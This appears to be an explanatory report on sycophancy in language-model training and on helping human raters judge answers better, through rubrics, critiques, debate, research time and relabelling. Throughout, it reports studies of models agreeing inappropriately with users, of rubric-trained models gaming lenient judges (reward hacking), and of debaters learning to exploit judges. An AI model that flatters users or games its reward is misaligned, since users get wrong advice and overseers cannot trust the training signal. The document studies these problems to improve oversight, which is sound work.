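After 1,000 training steps, the researchers gave each model 3,328 messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement. A different grader, which was told whether each user's claim was valid, judged the answers.

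| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasises the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Suppresses the value | 36.93% |

The emphasised rubrics produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than their opposites. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average gap grew during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 at the end.

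Emphasising a value added only about two points compared with the neutral rubric. This is the more relevant figure because a developer who writes a rubric for supportiveness is choosing between a rubric like that and a neutral one. A typical value would probably add less, since the researchers had picked values for this effect. When they tried 20 values at random, some of the gaps were positive and others negative. They used one small model and one training method, and they do not present the result as an estimate for commercial systems.

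The experiment is good evidence that the wording of a rubric can cause sycophancy, since the paired models differed only in the rubric. It also suggests an easy precaution, which is to check the rubric before training. A developer who reads the social harmony rubric will see the instruction to spare users from corrections and can delete it. The preferences of a crowd of raters are much harder to find and remove.

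### Whose account prevails

The main argument for guidelines is that a developer who knows that raters reward length, confidence or flattery can tell them not to, and outsiders can criticise the instruction if the developer publishes it. OpenAI argues that a public target lets people tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or deliberate. Someone who dislikes the tobacco plan can at least see that OpenAI meant the model to write it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, after the October revision, the company also asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck.

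Guidelines also make raters more consistent, but by moving the judgment from many people to a few. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Spec, dozens of employees have contributed text, and staff from research, product, policy, legal and communications teams give input. The public can comment but does not approve the final version. Recruitment can also favor the developer's view. Buyl and colleagues note that OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly by how well they agreed with its researchers. High agreement with a guideline may then mean only that the developer hired people who already shared its opinion.

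Some of that opinion may concern the company's own interests. The 2025 Spec lists protecting OpenAI "from legal and reputational harm" among its aims. This need not hurt users, since dangerous medical advice harms both them and the company's reputation. But the two interests differ when the assistant could safely give a tired user a useful answer and instead only tells them to see a doctor. Referrals always protect the company but help only users who need a doctor. If a guideline rewards referrals, the label won't show whether the guideline's author meant to protect the user or the company.

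OpenAI also says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This commitment is valuable because users can hold the company to it. But OpenAI decides what counts as beneficial time, and outsiders cannot check the commitment against the instructions that raters and judges receive.

Users keep some control during the conversation, because many of the Spec's principles are defaults and they can explicitly override those on truthfulness and objectivity. The baker could tell the assistant not to comment on her finances. Being able to do so protects her from a developer who misjudges what she wants, provided she knows what she is giving up. But she is unlikely to ask about the shortfall, because she has not noticed it, so whether she hears about it depends on the default.

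For the same reason, a model's obedience to its guidelines is weak evidence that it serves users. In OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s, and the company attributes part of the improvement over older models to better alignment. The tests compare answers with OpenAI's account of good behaviour, so they cannot reveal a mistake in that account. If it were mistaken, a model that followed it more closely would still score higher.

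## Helping raters judge better

A guideline can tell raters to reward justified warnings, but raters still have to decide whether a given warning is justified. They may not know the subject, have time to check the warning or notice the detail that matters. Even when they have the facts, they may lean towards the answer that sounds better. Specialists, extra time, machine-written critiques and debates between models each address some of these problems.

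Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. Answer A says yes, gives a dose and recommends taking it with food. Answer B, the correct one, says that ibuprofen is probably best avoided because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. It suggests paracetamol, but adds that regular use can also affect warfarin, so the user should check with a pharmacist.

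### One comparison, three judges

A rater with three minutes and no help may find A clear and B evasive. Crowdworkers in Hosking's study missed more factual errors when an answer sounded assertive, as A does. Suppose 40 of 100 such raters choose B.

Now suppose that a language model writes a critique of each answer. If it points out that ibuprofen and warfarin together can cause bleeding, the rater has one claim to look up instead of two whole answers. But the critic may miss the error in A, or wrongly object that B's caution about paracetamol is needless. Suppose it catches the error 80% of the time and raises a false objection to B 20% of the time, independently. Raters reject an answer if it is the only one criticised, and otherwise choose as they did before. B then wins

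0.8 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.4 ≈ 77%

of the comparisons. If the critic falsely objects to B 60% of the time, B wins only 54%. A careful answer makes more claims and so gives a critic more to object to, which makes false alarms especially costly here.

A pharmacist needs neither the critique nor much time. She knows about the interaction, rejects A and recognises that B's hedges are accurate.

### Specialists and the rubrics they write

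Specialists supply knowledge, but few developers could pay them to read every answer in training. It is cheaper to have them write a rubric for each request, which an LLM judge then applies. *Medmarks* (2026) describes the best-known collection of such rubrics, HealthBench, for which 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote criteria for individual health conversations. Several physicians also validated a shared set of 34 criteria for behaviour such as emergency referrals.

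Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such rubrics into a training signal. In the simplest version, a judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is

sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights.

A rubric for the warfarin question might give 1.0 for mentioning the bleeding risk, 0.9 for not recommending ibuprofen, 0.7 for suggesting an alternative and 0.3 for mentioning a pharmacist. Answer A would score 0 and answer B would score 1.

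The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The judge in these runs read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating:

| What the judge received in training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, drafted without a reference answer | 32.0% |
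| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, drafted from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Given a good reference answer, a model wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians'. Expert knowledge still mattered, but the reference answer could supply it. The test also used physicians' rubrics, so it shows that the trained model learned to meet such criteria, which may not be the same as helping patients.

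Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found two ways for the score to rise without better answers, one of which is a lenient judge. They trained a model in medicine with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as Gunjal and colleagues had, and checked the judge's marks against those of three stronger models. The share of newly awarded credit, by weight, that all three rejected rose from 39% at first to 65% by the end. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The lenient judge's typical errors were giving full credit for half of a two-part criterion or for a claim that the answer only implied. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls credit for missing content "vacuous credit" and reports that correcting one such mark can reverse whether training favours an answer.

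The other problem is an incomplete rubric, which a better judge cannot fix. The three strong models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

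About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. An answer C that repeated everything in B, except that it said paracetamol never affects warfarin, and added six paragraphs about posture would also score 1. Physicians' rubrics are less imbalanced, but 76% of HealthBench's weight still rewards inclusion. The judges without rubrics were language models, so their verdict is weaker evidence than a specialist's would be. Even so, a developer could reasonably have specialists list likely errors as well as required facts.

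### More time and better sources

Extra time should help a rater who could find the answer but has to choose before then. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes to research each of 48 questions on the web. The questions were about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants first saw GPT-4's answer and knew that it was usually, but not always, right. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

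Participants without the list were right 74% of the time, and those with it 73%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted all of them without research would have done slightly better. Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group who earned $15 for each correct answer. Participants seem to have taken support for any part of the answer as support for its conclusion. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

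Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer. They averaged 73%, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few to establish much, but the result is a reason to test whether raters do better if they research a question before reading the answers.

Developers can also reserve raters' time for the cases where it helps most. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and a model with web search judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes 80.6% and the model 87.7%. The model judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, majority votes were right 71.3% of the time and the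 model 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Accuracy reached 91.3% when these raters also saw the model's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict. Showing the verdict, explanation and confidence made raters rely on the model too much. As raters gained practice, the benefit of seeing only the evidence disappeared, and the more leading kinds of help began to make them worse at judging.

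### Critiques and the pull to defer

A critique points a rater to a possible mistake and may supply the knowledge needed to recognise it. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues extended the idea to programming requests from OpenAI's own training data, using RLHF to train a critic called CriticGPT.

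Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train CriticGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. That figure measures approval, so it has the weakness CriticGPT was supposed to correct. The results on inserted bugs are better evidence because the researchers knew what a good critique should find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

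CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critique and could delete or add comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones, so in this case people helped mainly by removing false alarms. They also wrote more thorough critiques than contractors who worked without help.

More recent experiments with other kinds of help are less encouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions about subjects such as factual accuracy, deception and unsafe plans by agents. Some raters worked alone. Others saw a model's three best answers in random order, with reasons for each, or reviewed the task in parts that a model had mostly filled in.

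| Majority of three raters | Correct overall | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Claude Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| With three candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| With the task divided up by Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Raters working alone could have corrected Sonnet on about 13 of every 100 questions, but on only about seven when they saw its candidate answers. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but one of the three candidates was right, raters seldom picked the right one. On a test of deception, they did so 11% of the time. The researchers caution that they did not establish that the help caused these differences. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 122 questions the model was unsure about. Showing people the model's two best answers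 raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but produced no significant gain when it was wrong.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the model. Overall accuracy can hide this problem, because deferring to a model that is usually right produces many correct labels. But the labels that matter most for correcting the model are those for cases where it is wrong.

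A helper may also share the faults of the model it checks. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of Sonnet and Gemini correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.41 for people and a model. If developers train the critic on raters' approval too, it may learn to write objections that sound expert. The bugs OpenAI inserted offer some protection because contractors can judge the critique against a known fact. A developer could also plant errors in medical or legal answers, but would find it hard to plant one in advice about whether to leave a partner.

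### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The debate can give the judge knowledge they lack, and it counters bias by making them hear the case against their own belief. In the warfarin example, one model would have to defend ibuprofen while the other could quote the warning on the packet.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, using 68 judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views of the disease. Two copies of GPT-4o, both with access to relevant sources, argued for three rounds, and the judge could question them. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single adviser argued for a randomly assigned side, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser talked judges with mainstream views out of a correct answer in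 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate. Among sceptical judges, debate's advantage over the adviser was not statistically significant.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with a single adviser, accuracy ended near 50%. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not raise accuracy further.

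Carro and colleagues review earlier results, which were mixed. Short debates did not help judges with reading comprehension when the judges lacked full access to the text. Debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone, and one study found that it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at answering the question.

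Language models were less reliable judges than people in the new study. When the researchers gave the models no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who replaces human judges with a small model therefore cannot assume that the human results will hold.

The single adviser is also an easy baseline for debate to beat, because it defends the wrong answer half the time and most assistants are right more often than that. Recchia and colleagues made a harder comparison in a separate study, in which 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about problems it got right 75% of the time. Half of the people first read its arguments for both answers. Reading them did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but it did make people more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong. That could be more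 valuable for preference labels than the overall result suggests, because it would lower the false positive rate.

Developers can also use debate directly in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a setup where the judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, then sets the reward. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which training with debate reduced gaming of the reward, and another in which debaters learned to exploit the judge even as accuracy in mathematics rose.

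### Knowing the subject and knowing the user

The pharmacist who rejects answer A may still not know whether B is good advice for this user. She knows to ask whether the user has liver disease or already takes a cold remedy containing paracetamol, but she has no way to ask them. Either might call for a different warning.

HealthBench has the same limitation. *Medmarks* explains that a language model generated most HealthBench conversations from situations that physicians had listed, so most have no patient who could supply a missing fact or report what happened. The physicians could still write a criterion that rewards asking for the missing fact. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), models remain unreliable at seeking context on this benchmark, even though average scores doubled within a year.

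Critiques and debates cannot supply the missing facts about the user's situation either, since two models debating the tenant's deposit would not have read the lease. Helping raters understand the subject may even make them too confident in an answer that depends on those facts. The remedy is to give raters the user's context or to reward the assistant for asking about it.

### Auditing and reweighting labels

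A developer can also look for bias in labels after collecting them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid, how open the user seemed to disagreement, and what the claim was about. The developer can then change how much each group counts in training.

Suppose the user is right in 900 of 1,000 comparisons and wrong in 100. Raters choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time when the user is right and 30% when the user is wrong, which is 75% overall. A reward model that cannot distinguish the two groups learns a reward gap of ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.10, in favour of agreement. If each of the 100 comparisons where the user is wrong counts nine times, the two groups have equal weight. The overall rate then falls to 55%, and the gap falls to about 0.20.

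Reweighting leaves the data only about as informative as 360 equally weighted comparisons. It works only if raters judged the smaller group well. If they chose agreement 60% of the time even when the user was wrong, the extra weight would go to labels that are mostly wrong. A reward model that could detect false claims would then learn to favour agreement with them, whatever the weights. The developer would have to collect new labels for those comparisons, perhaps from specialists, or subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward.

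The audit also depends on who or what decides which claims are valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an LLM judge, which may repeat a popular misconception that the raters also hold. The researchers did not train a model on reweighted labels, so the effect of reweighting on an assistant's behaviour is unknown.

Auditing for lapses of attention requires different records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that researchers usually cannot see how long raters had been working, when they took breaks or what they had read beforehand. A developer that recorded this could check whether raters' preference for confident answers grows late in a shift and, if it does, collect the labels from those hours again.

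### A direct test

Most of these experiments measure whether help brings raters' judgments closer to an answer key. To find out whether it brings them closer to users' informed interests, researchers would need to collect judgments of the same answers from unaided raters, aided raters and the users themselves once they know the outcome.

Suitable requests, such as those about deposit disputes, returns of faulty goods or home repairs, would have consequences within weeks. A user can act on only one answer, so nobody can say from experience which of two was better. The researchers would have to give each user one answer at random and compare average outcomes between kinds of answer, such as those with and without a warning about a possible problem. If 60% of users did well with one kind and 50% with the other, the study would need nearly 400 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting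 the difference. For safety, the developer would have to be willing to release both answers, which rules out testing answer A on people who take warfarin.

Raters would all compare the same pairs of answers, but they would be randomly assigned to work alone, with a critique, with a debate, or with extra time and sources. Specialists would form another group. The researchers should report results separately for cases where the help was wrong, since those are the cases where deferring to it does harm. They should also ask users to rate the answers before they know the outcome, to see how much of any disagreement between raters and users comes from the raters' distance from the user's situation and how much from the timing of the ratings.

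A developer has reason to pay for help that moves raters' choices towards the answers that turned out better. If aided raters agree more with one another and with the specialists, but no more with the users, they probably lack facts about the users' lives that no expert could have supplied.
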